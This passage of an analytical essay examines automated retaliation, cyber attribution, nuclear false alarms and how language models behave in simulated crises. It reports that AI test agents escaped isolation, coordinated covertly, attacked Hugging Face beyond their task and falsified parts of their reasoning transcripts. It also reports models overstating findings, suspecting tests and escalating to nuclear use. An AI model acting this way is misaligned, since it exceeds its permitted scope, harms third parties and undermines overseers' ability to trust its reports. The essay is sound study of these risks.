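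DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported on 15 October that officials had not yet settled how the programme would pay or protect companies. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives of the companies best able to work at scale will accept such poorly defined risks. If Bailey is right, the work may go to smaller specialist firms and traditional defence contractors.

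Military cyber operations have separate rules. Until 2018, officials from several agencies reviewed proposed operations under a directive from President Obama. The first Trump administration replaced that directive with a policy meant to let commanders act more freely. Many of the details are secret, so the public cannot tell whether any military system is allowed to strike back without a person's approval.

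### Japan's active cyber defence law

Japan gave a similar power to the state alone. A law that parliament passed in May 2025 lets the police enter and disable servers that attackers are using, including servers abroad. The Self-Defence Forces can help counter especially sophisticated attacks. The government can also analyse some internet traffic that crosses Japan's borders, but not the content of messages. The law takes effect in stages, with full operation planned for 2027.

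Under Japan's law, an independent commission normally has to approve an operation before officials disable a server. If there is no time to ask, officials can act first and notify the commission afterwards. At least in emergencies, then, the law allows the need for speed to justify retaliation as well as containment, and the commission's review comes too late to prevent a mistake.

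## Can a defender know who attacked before striking back?

Japan's commission can ask officials how they know that a server belongs to an attacker. Software that hacks back has to decide this by itself, and it can be wrong in three ways. It can mistake a fault, a test or maintenance work for an attack. It can misidentify the machine responsible, or the person or state behind that machine. It can also misjudge whether that person or state intended the attack.

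Containment usually requires knowing only whether there is an attack, but retaliation requires all three answers, which makes a mistake more likely. Suppose a security team is 90 per cent sure of each answer, assuming the others are right. The chance that all three are right is about 73 per cent (0.9³). By the formula for acting on a warning, striking back is then worthwhile only if waiting would do more than about 37 per cent as much harm as a mistaken strike.

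### What the evidence can show

Evidence of an attack, such as an unfamiliar program or a password used from two countries at once, is mostly inside the defender's own network. A hired tester or a botched update can leave some of the same signs, but the defender can often find out the cause by asking whoever runs the affected system. Whether an attack has happened is therefore usually the quickest of the three questions to answer.

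Working out the source depends on evidence that the attacker had a chance to tamper with.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Network addresses | The last computer that the traffic passed through | Attackers route traffic through other people's computers |
| Code | Similarities to earlier malicious programs | Anyone can copy code or imitate another group's habits |
| Infrastructure, such as rented servers and accounts | Who has used the same equipment before | Attackers steal accounts and take over each other's servers |
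| Working hours and language | A likely time zone or country | Both are easy to fake |
| Intelligence, such as intercepted messages | Who gave the order | Sources can lie or be mistaken, and outsiders can rarely check them |

Attackers sometimes take over each other's servers. In October 2019, British and American agencies reported that Turla, a group that analysts link to Russia, had been using the tools and servers of Iranian hackers. A victim could have correctly traced an attack to the Iranian hackers' server and still blamed the wrong country.

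The addresses, code and infrastructure used in an attack can all point to the same wrong culprit, because one attacker may control all three. Similarly, two missile sensors that share a faulty computer can give the same false warning. Intelligence is more valuable than this technical evidence partly because it reaches the defender by a separate route.

The attacker's intention is the hardest to establish. Spies and saboteurs may break in the same way, and it may take months for their actions to show which they are. Malicious software can also spread to victims its author never intended. The best evidence of intention is a record of the orders given, which a defender almost never has in the first hours.

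### Two wrong suspects

In February 1998 intruders used a known flaw to break into unclassified computers at American military bases. The United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, and some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Officials suspected that Iraq was trying to disrupt these preparations. The investigation, known as Solar Sunrise, instead led to two teenagers in California and Ehud Tenenbaum, an 18-year-old in Israel who had been coaching them. FBI agents searched the Californians' homes on 25 February, about three weeks after the intrusions began, and Israeli police arrested Tenenbaum in March.

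The attack was real, and it did pass through a computer in the Emirates, but it started elsewhere. A program that struck back at the last address it could trace would have damaged an internet provider in a friendly country. People made a different mistake: they expected Iraq to act, so they took an ambiguous address as a sign of Iraqi involvement.

Olympic Destroyer was malicious software designed to mislead investigators. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, it wiped computers belonging to the organisers and disrupted the website and Wi-Fi. Parts of it resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean group, and others resembled Chinese groups' code. The file also contained a hidden record of the tools used to build it, which looked conclusive because it exactly matched the record in a known Lazarus program.

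Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, showed on 8 March, 27 days after the attack, that the record was forged, because the rest of the file could not have come from those tools. The Washington Post had already reported on 24 February, 15 days after the attack, that American intelligence officials correctly blamed Russian military intelligence. A formal accusation took 32 months, until the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020.

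Software that scored suspects by similarity would probably have assigned its highest confidence to the clue the attackers had planted. If it had then struck North Korea, the strike would have come on the night athletes from the two Koreas marched together at the ceremony.

### The outages of November 2026

Sometimes there is no attacker to find. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine large technology failures in the United States between 12 and 17 November 2026, including failures affecting Microsoft 365, air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA. Americans sent 6.4 million reports in one week to Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, according to *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026).

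The worst failure came on 13 November, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. President Trump knew within 30 minutes, according to CBS News' *A timeline of Trump administration's response to FAA ground stop* (2026). In a headline that day, Fortune noted that the failures followed a Chinese AI espionage scandal and asked whether there was "a common answer".

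Officials instead blamed a contractor's work on a router in Arkansas. Rahmanan (2026) describes in *The FAA's explanation is more terrifying than a cover-up* how the router flooded the network with more than 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and the trouble spread to 17 of the country's 22 air traffic control centres. It still looked suspicious that a second router, in Texas, began flooding the network at the same time, even though it had been through the same upgrade weeks earlier.

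Ruling out an attack took days. On the first evening, the Secretary of Homeland Security said it didn't appear to be one, but that "there's nothing certain right now". Two days later, according to *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have* (Ma, 2026), the FBI was helping to examine both routers and the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, was still qualifying his denials. Duffy said the intelligence agencies had seen none of the chatter or "footprints" that normally go with a cyberattack. This is weaker evidence than the absence of satellite warnings in November 1979, because no sensor covers every way into a computer network.

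The other explanations were just as ordinary. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) reports that Chase blamed a software bug, Apple blamed an internal update, and the NSA blamed routine maintenance. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of an attack.

Failures can cluster without an attacker if they share a cause. Senator Mark Warner blamed a rush to patch software, which is plausible because many organisations were hurrying to fix flaws that AI had found. But Hochstein found reports explicitly linking only one of the nine failures, the NSA's, to such work. Downdetector's research chief thought the cluster was "a bit of a coincidence".

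An automatic defence on the air traffic network could have correctly detected a flood of traffic from two routers. Disconnecting the routers might have helped whether a saboteur or a technician had caused the flood. Retaliating would have required identifying an attacker, and any identification would have been a guess.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, announced that an intruder had broken into its production computers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not know whose agents they were. They belonged to OpenAI, and nobody there had told them to attack Hugging Face.

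OpenAI had been testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release, on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, each trying to exploit a flaw in a piece of practice software. Many of the 898 exercises may have been impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them.

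Agents that got stuck started looking for ways to cheat. They could all install software from one internal server, and they discovered they could leave messages for each other there. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on the server. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

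| July 2026 | What the agents did | What the companies knew |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Reached the internet through a flaw in the software server | OpenAI did not notice |
| 9 | Took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud service | Neither company noticed |
| 10 | Found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset | Neither company noticed |
| 11–13 | Ran commands on 41 Hugging Face workers (processes that handle users' data) and copied private code | Hugging Face detected an intrusion and shut it out |
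| 16 | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| 17 | | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected |
| 19 | Broke further into OpenAI's research computers | OpenAI received an alert but saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | | The two companies realised that they were investigating the same agents |
| 21 | | OpenAI announced its part in the attack |

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions, and its own AI agents sorted through them in hours instead of days. It could tell the attacker was a swarm of agents working from short-lived machines, and it guessed correctly that they were running on something like a security research tool. But it couldn't tell whether the model behind them was a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a freely available one without restrictions.

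The source of the intrusion became clear only when the companies compared evidence. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company so it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its intruder had stolen them. Its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's software server. The name alone would not have proved that OpenAI was the source, because an intruder's traffic can also contain the names of other victims, and three days earlier OpenAI had been asking whether it was a victim.

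This was nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems and a week after their last recorded action there. Faster analysis by Hugging Face would probably not have shortened the wait much, because the evidence that settled the question was on OpenAI's computers.

### What automatic retaliation would have hit

The program on Modal, the obvious target for retaliation, belonged to a Modal customer who had nothing to do with the attack. Hugging Face's detailed timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, calls the program a "launchpad" and describes it as the agents' base for the whole campaign.

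Other targets would have been no better. OpenAI (2026) reported in a 28 July update to its public statement that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident, one to relay traffic and another to store data. They also passed information through public websites for sharing text and taking screenshots. They sent orders to the machines they had taken over at Hugging Face through a public dataset on Hugging Face itself, so a Hugging Face program that attacked the source of those orders would have attacked Hugging Face's own systems.

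The best argument for attacking the launchpad is that disabling it early might have slowed the agents down. But they had other relays, and Hugging Face could get much of the same benefit within its own systems by deleting the dataset that carried the orders and canceling the stolen key that had let the launchpad join its private network. Wiping the launchpad would also have destroyed evidence. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine while it was stopping the intrusion and used them to reconstruct the attack.

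A defender whose tracing program had correctly identified OpenAI within seconds could still have misread what the company was doing. The agents chose to attack, and some recognised that this went beyond their task, but no person at OpenAI had ordered it. The agents' motive is also in some dispute. OpenAI and Hugging Face first concluded that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the exercises, but Wijk and colleagues, who had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, think they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The transcripts are imperfect evidence because agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of those examined. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

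Schneier, a security specialist, thinks the accident would have caused an international crisis if the model had been Chinese. I find this hard to dispute, because the accident would have looked the same to Hugging Face.

The intrusion resembles the NORAD alarm of November 1979, when a simulated attack reached live warning screens. Both began as tests that spread beyond where they were supposed to run. Officers in 1979 could expose the error by checking the sensors, because no missiles were coming. The 2026 intrusion was real, so every check would have confirmed it, but Hugging Face could still have wrongly believed that somebody had meant to attack it.

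After 1979, NORAD told everyone about tests in advance, which helped officers dismiss false data at once. At OpenAI, however, knowing about a test made a real warning look harmless. On 27 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI security tool detected agents scanning the company's research network. Staff correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.

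### Is attribution fast enough?

Attribution has improved a good deal since 1998. Security companies have spent years cataloguing the tools and habits of particular groups, and attackers get careless. The hacking of Sony Pictures came to light in November 2014, and the FBI blamed North Korea 25 days later. In February 2022 the White House took about three days to blame Russian military intelligence for flooding Ukrainian banks and government websites with traffic, because American officials had seen the traffic coming from machines they already linked to that agency.

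The dates of public announcements also make attribution look slower than it is. Governments may know who attacked long before they say so, as the early leak about Olympic Destroyer suggests, and some of the delay comes from diplomacy or preparing criminal charges. But the quick attributions that become public are likely to be those with unusually good evidence.

Attribution can be immediate if the defender is already watching the attacker. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported in 2018 that Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian group, and could see its members through a security camera. In 2014, the Dutch warned the Americans while the group was attacking the US State Department.

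Three days is fast enough for sanctions, a public accusation or a counterattack that people have considered, but far too slow for a program that retaliates in seconds. Nothing in these cases suggests that a program using only the victim's own logs could reliably identify the attacker within seconds.

Cases like the Dutch one are the exception, and they might support a prepared strike on a machine that spies have already identified. But people would have done the attribution in advance, and it can go out of date. Turla's use of Iranian servers shows that a known machine can come under someone else's control. Software would have to check who was using the machine at the moment of the strike, and whether they were stealing files or preparing to destroy them. The spies would also risk losing their view of the attacker, since the strike could reveal their presence.

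## Do AI models judge a warning better than people?

Software that cannot identify an attacker within seconds might still be better than a person at judging whether there is an attack. If it were much better, it could prevent some of the false alarms that people have had to catch. That would also weaken the main objection to automatic retaliation, which is that the machine may retaliate when no attack has happened.

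### What a model could add

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended using AI to help detect launches and combine data from several sensors. It hoped this could "potentially eliminate false detections" (quoted in Tamburrini 2023, *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*). The commission wanted people to keep deciding whether to launch.

Some past alarms suggest where AI could help. A model with access to diplomatic mail could have matched Norway's letter about its 1995 research rocket to the Russian radar track in seconds. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that AI can take in more data than people, especially unstructured data, and process it faster. In October 1979, though, ordinary software might have been enough to identify the falling rocket body, by comparing the radar track with a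 catalogue of objects about to leave orbit.

A model also doesn't get bored or frightened. Hawley's complaint that people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens does not apply to software. The stress of a gunfight would not have made a program aboard the Vincennes mistake a climbing aircraft for a descending one.

Shanahan accepts that AI could make detection and tracking more consistent. He still thinks the dangers would probably outweigh the benefits if AI greatly sped up nuclear decisions or reduced people's role in them. In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems.

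### No real attacks to learn from

In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green saw promise in using AI for early warning but, like Messmer, worried about the lack of real data to train it on. A model can learn what a missile looks like from test launches and space rockets, but not what an enemy's opening attack would look like, especially if the enemy tried to disguise it.

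The lack of attacks is an even bigger problem for testing. From 1977 to 1983, American officers held 18,795 conferences about routine events and possible threats. A program that always answered "no attack" would have been right every time. Testers can therefore use the record to measure how often a model raises false alarms, but not how often it would miss a real attack.

If a model judged all 18,795 events correctly, we could be 95 per cent confident that its false alarm rate was below about 1 in 6,300. At the rate of events in 1983, that could still mean a false alarm every 21 months, so even a perfect result would not show that false alarms would be very rare.

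Designers can use simulated attacks in place of missing real data, but the model then learns what they expect an attack to look like. The test data that appeared on NORAD's screens in November 1979 was also a simulated attack, and a model trained on similar simulations might have been very confident that it was real. Direct data from the satellites and radars would have exposed the error to the model, but the officers caught it by checking the same data.

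The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. The paper says the resulting bias contributed to a war scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. A faster program using the same data would have had the same bias.

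Models can also make mistakes that no person would. Researchers have made image-recognition programs classify school buses as ostriches by changing the pictures in ways people can hardly see. Tamburrini argues that people must therefore check an AI system's warnings, and that checking may use up the time the system was supposed to save. This objection is strong when the system reports an attack. It is weaker for the thousands of harmless detections, because a model that dismissed those could free officers to study the few that remain. But if nobody checks what the model dismisses, a real attack could be missed.

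### Language models in simulated crises

Most published experiments with language models test what they advise a country to do in a crisis, not how well they judge whether a warning is true. The experiments are still relevant because a model that advises on one may well advise on the other. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out that models could still shape the assessments and options that leaders see.

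In 2024 Rivera and colleagues ran war games in which language models played eight countries, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models they tested, which are now obsolete, were prone to sudden escalation, in rare cases to nuclear use. GPT-4-Base escalated the most and was the only one not trained on people's ratings of its answers, which suggests that such training affects how readily a model escalates.

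*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a more elaborate study, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from about 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In more than 300 turns, no model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing.

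The most relevant result is the effect of deadlines, because a missile warning always comes with one. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its win rate against the other models also rose from zero to 75 per cent. Payne warns against testing a model's safety without varying the time pressure, because a model that looks restrained may behave very differently when time is short.

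This should be applied to a real warning with care, for two reasons. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from the rest of the story. Also, a losing player who let time run out was certain to lose, whereas a president who waits out a missile warning may still be able to retaliate.

The games also included accidents, in which the software replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and only that player knew. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a lesser action and an accident escalated it. These accidents test whether a model can recognise an unintended attack, but not whether it can recognise a false warning, because the attack in the game really happened.

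Jensen and colleagues tested more models on much simpler questions. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country the model was advising. They repeated each prompt five times and collected about 380,000 answers. On the escalation questions, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

| Escalation questions | Result |
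|---|---|
| Answers choosing nuclear threat or use | 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) |
| Answers choosing nuclear use | Under 2 per cent for every model |
| Prompts on which all five runs agreed | 43 per cent |
| Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers | 24 per cent |
| Nuclear threat or use when advising the United States | 10 per cent |
| Nuclear threat or use when advising North Korea | 31 per cent |

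The models were much more restrained than in Payne's games, at least about using nuclear weapons. The experiments differ in too many ways to establish why, but one reason may be that Payne's players had a rival to beat and a history of that rival's moves.

The disagreement between runs is a serious problem for an adviser. On almost a quarter of the prompts, whether a leader was advised to use nuclear weapons could depend on which run he saw. Some of this disagreement is easy to fix, because the researchers used a setting that deliberately adds randomness. But making a model more consistent wouldn't necessarily improve its judgement. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often. A vote among five runs of one model wouldn't provide independent evidence, since all five could share the same error.

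Even the language of the question can affect a model's answer. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models each made one decision at the end of the same crisis. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The differences between countries in the benchmark could reflect real differences in nuclear policy, but it is hard to think of a good reason for a difference between languages.

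Simulations are good at finding influences like these that shouldn't affect a judgement but do. They can't show how often a model would be wrong in a real alarm, because the scenarios contain no stream of sensor data to assess, and Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers or human answers for comparison. The models may also behave differently when they know they are playing a game. In the language experiment, the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. Developers have also released stronger models since these tests.

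### A test with a false warning

One small experiment compared how people and models respond to a false warning. Tao, in *AI-nuclear integration*, summarises an undergraduate thesis that tested 113 people and two now very old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Participants read five crisis scenarios between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. They estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike first. People had 105 seconds for each scenario.

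Some participants also saw advice that supposedly came from a military AI system. In the last crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the system put the chance of attack at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| Who decided | Launched with no AI advice | Launched after AI advice that had been reliable so far |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8.8% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 90% |

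The models did slightly better than people when they had only the indicators, but worse when another machine gave them a false warning. People caught that kind of error in the nuclear alarms. GPT-3.5 also gave poor explanations. In five of its nine launches, it described the indicators themselves as alarming and did not mention the AI advice. An officer reading that explanation would have thought the evidence supported the warning.

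The experiment is too small to settle much. Each model ran only ten times in each condition, so GPT-4's 40 per cent launch rate represents four launches. Tao did not test how participants would respond to the same bad advice from a person, so the problem may be trust in advisers generally. Most of the human participants had no relevant expertise. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which tested people at the US Military Academy, found them less prone to automation bias than the public. Current models might also do much better than GPT-4, but there seems to be no published test of them on a similar false warning.

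### Guessing, overstating and suspecting a test

The best current evidence comes from tests and incidents that did not involve nuclear weapons. An assessor of a warning needs to be able to report that the evidence is unclear. The firm Artificial Analysis has a set of factual questions, AA-Omniscience, that tests whether models guess instead of declining to answer when they lack the knowledge, and leading models' results differ widely.

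These results come from factual questions rather than sensor readings, so they do not predict how often a model would wrongly report an attack. But they suggest that a government's choice of model could make the problem much better or worse. A low rate of guessing isn't enough, because a model could achieve it by declining to answer difficult questions, and an assessor that always answers "unclear" is no help during a missile warning.

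AI agents can also report findings they do not have. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to carry out most of an espionage campaign. Claude frequently overstated what it had found, for example by reporting login details that did not work. The hackers could discover the error by trying the details, but an officer who receives an overstated report of an attack may have only a few minutes and no similarly simple way to check it.

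A different problem would arise if a model suspected that its situation was not real. If it suspected a test as often during real events as during exercises, its suspicion would not help show whether an attack was real. Officers might also fail to notice the suspicion. Developers typically have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning, but the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

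Some suspicion would be useful, since exercises and faults have caused false alarms. Petrov was suspicious too, but he had specific reasons. A model that dismissed warnings because they resembled its past tests could miss a real attack. The reverse mistake happened in the July 2026 intrusion, when agents working on a test attacked a real company. Suspicion also makes testing less reliable, because a model that acts cautiously when it thinks people are testing it may act differently during a real alarm.

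### Why automated threats may still be tempting

A government might let a computer launch nuclear weapons even if the computer judged warnings no better than a person. Suppose a country threatens nuclear war to stop others from helping a small neighbour it has invaded. The threat is hard to believe, because carrying it out could bring devastating retaliation. It may be more believable if a computer would carry it out automatically, since the computer can be programmed to launch regardless of the consequences.

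Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. In some versions, Vladimir Putin explicitly threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. He either kept the launch decision for himself or announced that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian early warning detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

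The first experiment had 800 members of the public, and the third had 117 Members of Parliament. The table compares the automated threat with the one Putin controlled.

| Effect of automation | Public, September 2023 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | About 12 points higher | No clear difference |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | About 9 points lower |
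| Belief that Russia might launch by accident | About 13 points higher | No clear difference |

The second experiment, with about 1,060 members of the public, removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

The MPs' answers matter most because MPs are closer to the people who would decide. Their answers are somewhat puzzling, because automation made them more willing to back down without making them think that Russia was more likely to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer. MPs might also have found backing down easier to justify to voters when the threat was so unusual. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

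Automation makes such a threat more believable by removing the person who might refuse to carry it out, but that person could also have caught a false alarm. In the scenario, a Russian sensor error could start a nuclear war even if NATO had obeyed the warning. The system would be much more exposed to such errors than Perimeter, which waited for signs of nuclear explosions. If Putin could cancel the launch, he could correct a mistake, but NATO would have more reason to think he would also back down after a real attack on his forces.

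People's fear of an accident may even help the country making the threat, because it gives the other side another reason to back down. But that country would suffer from an accidental war too. More accurate sensors would reduce this conflict between credibility and safety by making mistaken launches rarer without making the threat less believable. They would not help if the computer correctly detected an attack that the leaders, on reflection, did not want to answer with nuclear weapons.

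A government could also announce an automatic system and secretly leave it off. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, recognise that the temptation to bluff would make real systems less believable. Few states would show an enemy their source code to prove that a system was on. In the experiments, respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed this. A real government would probably have weaker evidence, so the effect on it might be smaller.

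Schwartz and Horowitz describe the effects they found as "meaningful but modest" and advise NATO countries not to build computers that can launch by themselves. They recommend strengthening forces that could retaliate after a first strike, because a government that trusts those forces has less reason to want such a computer.

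## What happens when automatic systems react to each other?

People facing an automated system can stop and think before they respond. Suppose instead that countries A and B each have software that orders precautions when it detects signs of an attack. If A's software makes a mistake, the precautions it orders can give B's software a real reason for alarm.

1. A faulty chip produces a false missile warning in A, and A's software sends its bombers into the air.
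2. B's radar detects the bombers. B's software classifies the take-off as preparation for a strike and moves B's mobile missiles out of their bases.
3. A's satellites detect the missiles moving. A now has real evidence that B is preparing for war, and its software orders a stronger step.

By this point, replacing the chip would not help, because B's missiles would still be moving. Checking the sensors directly exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980, but here A's officers would find hostile activity that their own mistake had caused.

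Good sensors do not solve this, because A's satellites may be entirely independent of the faulty chip but still be detecting B's reply to the false alarm. B would probably have replied the same way whether or not it was planning an attack, so the reply should barely change the estimated odds of an attack. Software that counted it as a second independent warning could multiply those estimated odds by thousands.

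### How a small step grows or fades

If A's first precaution has a strength of 10, on a scale where 100 means open war, and each reply is *r* times as strong as the step before it, then the *n*th reply has a strength of 10 × *r*ⁿ.

| Number of replies | Each reply 20% stronger (*r* = 1.2) | Each reply 20% weaker (*r* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 24.9 | 3.3 |
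| 10 | 61.9 | 1.1 |
| 13 | 107 | 0.5 |

If each reply is slightly stronger than the last, the thirteenth takes the two countries past the level of open war, whereas if each is slightly weaker, the exchange has almost died out by then. Escalation can happen even if neither government wants a war. If each tries only to match the other but overestimates what it sees by 20 per cent, every reply will be that much stronger than the last.

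An exchange between two automatic systems can escalate even if one side always responds with less force than the other just used. If A responds with 1.5 times the force B used, and B responds with 0.8 times the force A used, each full round multiplies the force by 1.2 and the exchange grows. If B responds with only 0.6 times the force, each round multiplies it by 0.9 and the exchange fades.

The speed of replies affects whether anyone can change *r*, although it does not appear in the formula. Thirteen replies take almost two weeks at one a day, which gives leaders time to telephone each other or decide to ignore a provocation, but only 13 seconds at one a second.

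Real responses also escalate in steps rather than smoothly. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which leaders try to look tough in negotiations by programming "red lines" into their drone fleets. One violation sets off an automatic response that crosses a deeper red line on the other side, and the cascade ends in a global war. This requires each side's permitted response to cross the other's next red line. Designers could check for this if they could see both sets of rules, but governments would probably keep theirs secret.

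### Could an American alert have alarmed the Soviet Union?

After the June 1980 alarms, reporters asked Pentagon officials whether another one might start a "chain reaction" if Soviet duty officers saw the American alert on their own warning systems. According to the National Security Archive, an unnamed defence official would not rule this out, saying, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

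On 14 November 1979, five days after test data on NORAD's screens set off a false alert, Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter in a secret letter. He wrote that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that "there should be no errors in such matters". He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders at the time.

Some American officials suspected that Brezhnev's letter had a political motive, since NATO was then debating new nuclear missiles in Europe and Moscow could gain by casting doubt on American control of nuclear weapons. But Brezhnev sent the letter privately, so it was poorly suited to swaying public opinion. Marshal Shulman, the State Department adviser, thought the United States could not fault the Soviets for worrying. The letter is good evidence that Soviet leaders were concerned, but it doesn't show that their warning system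 had detected anything or that their military had reacted, because Brezhnev's officials could have learned of the alert from American newspapers.

The United States took 20 days to answer Brezhnev's message. Its reply called the message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Shulman considered the reply gratuitously insulting, and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had approved that version by accident. The Soviets responded on 19 December that they had raised a "profound and natural concern". The alarm was already over and the two governments had weeks to clear up the misunderstanding, but they still annoyed each other.

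When the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, asked about the 1980 false alarms, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie told him that human judgement would prevent any danger of war. This was a reasonable answer about the Americans who saw the false display, but it did not address how Soviet officers might respond to a real American alert.

It is uncertain how much the Soviets could have seen. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) describes the order to SAC's bomber crews as arguably reversible, with no potential for escalation on its own. This is plausible because the bombers stayed on the ground. The command aircraft that took off in the Pacific that night would have been easier to notice, and even a reversible step may alarm the other side before it is reversed.

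Part of the cycle happened in November 1983, when Soviet forces prepared for a real nuclear attack during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that simulated one. The Soviet Union put fighter-bombers in East Germany on 24-hour alert with nuclear bombs loaded, as Jones and Hoffman reported in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive include Politburo-level warnings about the risk of war from NATO's exercises that autumn.

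The cycle stopped there because the Americans did not raise their alert in response. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, knew of some unusual Soviet activity but advised against raising it. He did not know how far the Soviet preparations had gone. An automatic system with better information might have responded to them.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets provide the best records of automatic systems reacting to each other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that military AI systems could form feedback loops like those behind a "flash crash", a sudden fall in prices that mostly reverses within minutes. The best-known flash crash happened in the United States on 6 May 2010.

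At 2:32 p.m. a fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a bet on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's program was set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes this description from a joint report by two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

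The 9 per cent rule created the feedback. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Although trading was heavy, few traders wanted to keep what they bought. In one 14-second stretch, the regulators found, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

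By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. Trading resumed with an auction to set a new price. Prices stabilised and soon began to recover.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders a chance to place the orders that led to the recovery. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its claim. The pause helped by interrupting the selling and letting buyers come forward, even though nobody could have worked out the cause in five seconds. The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation.

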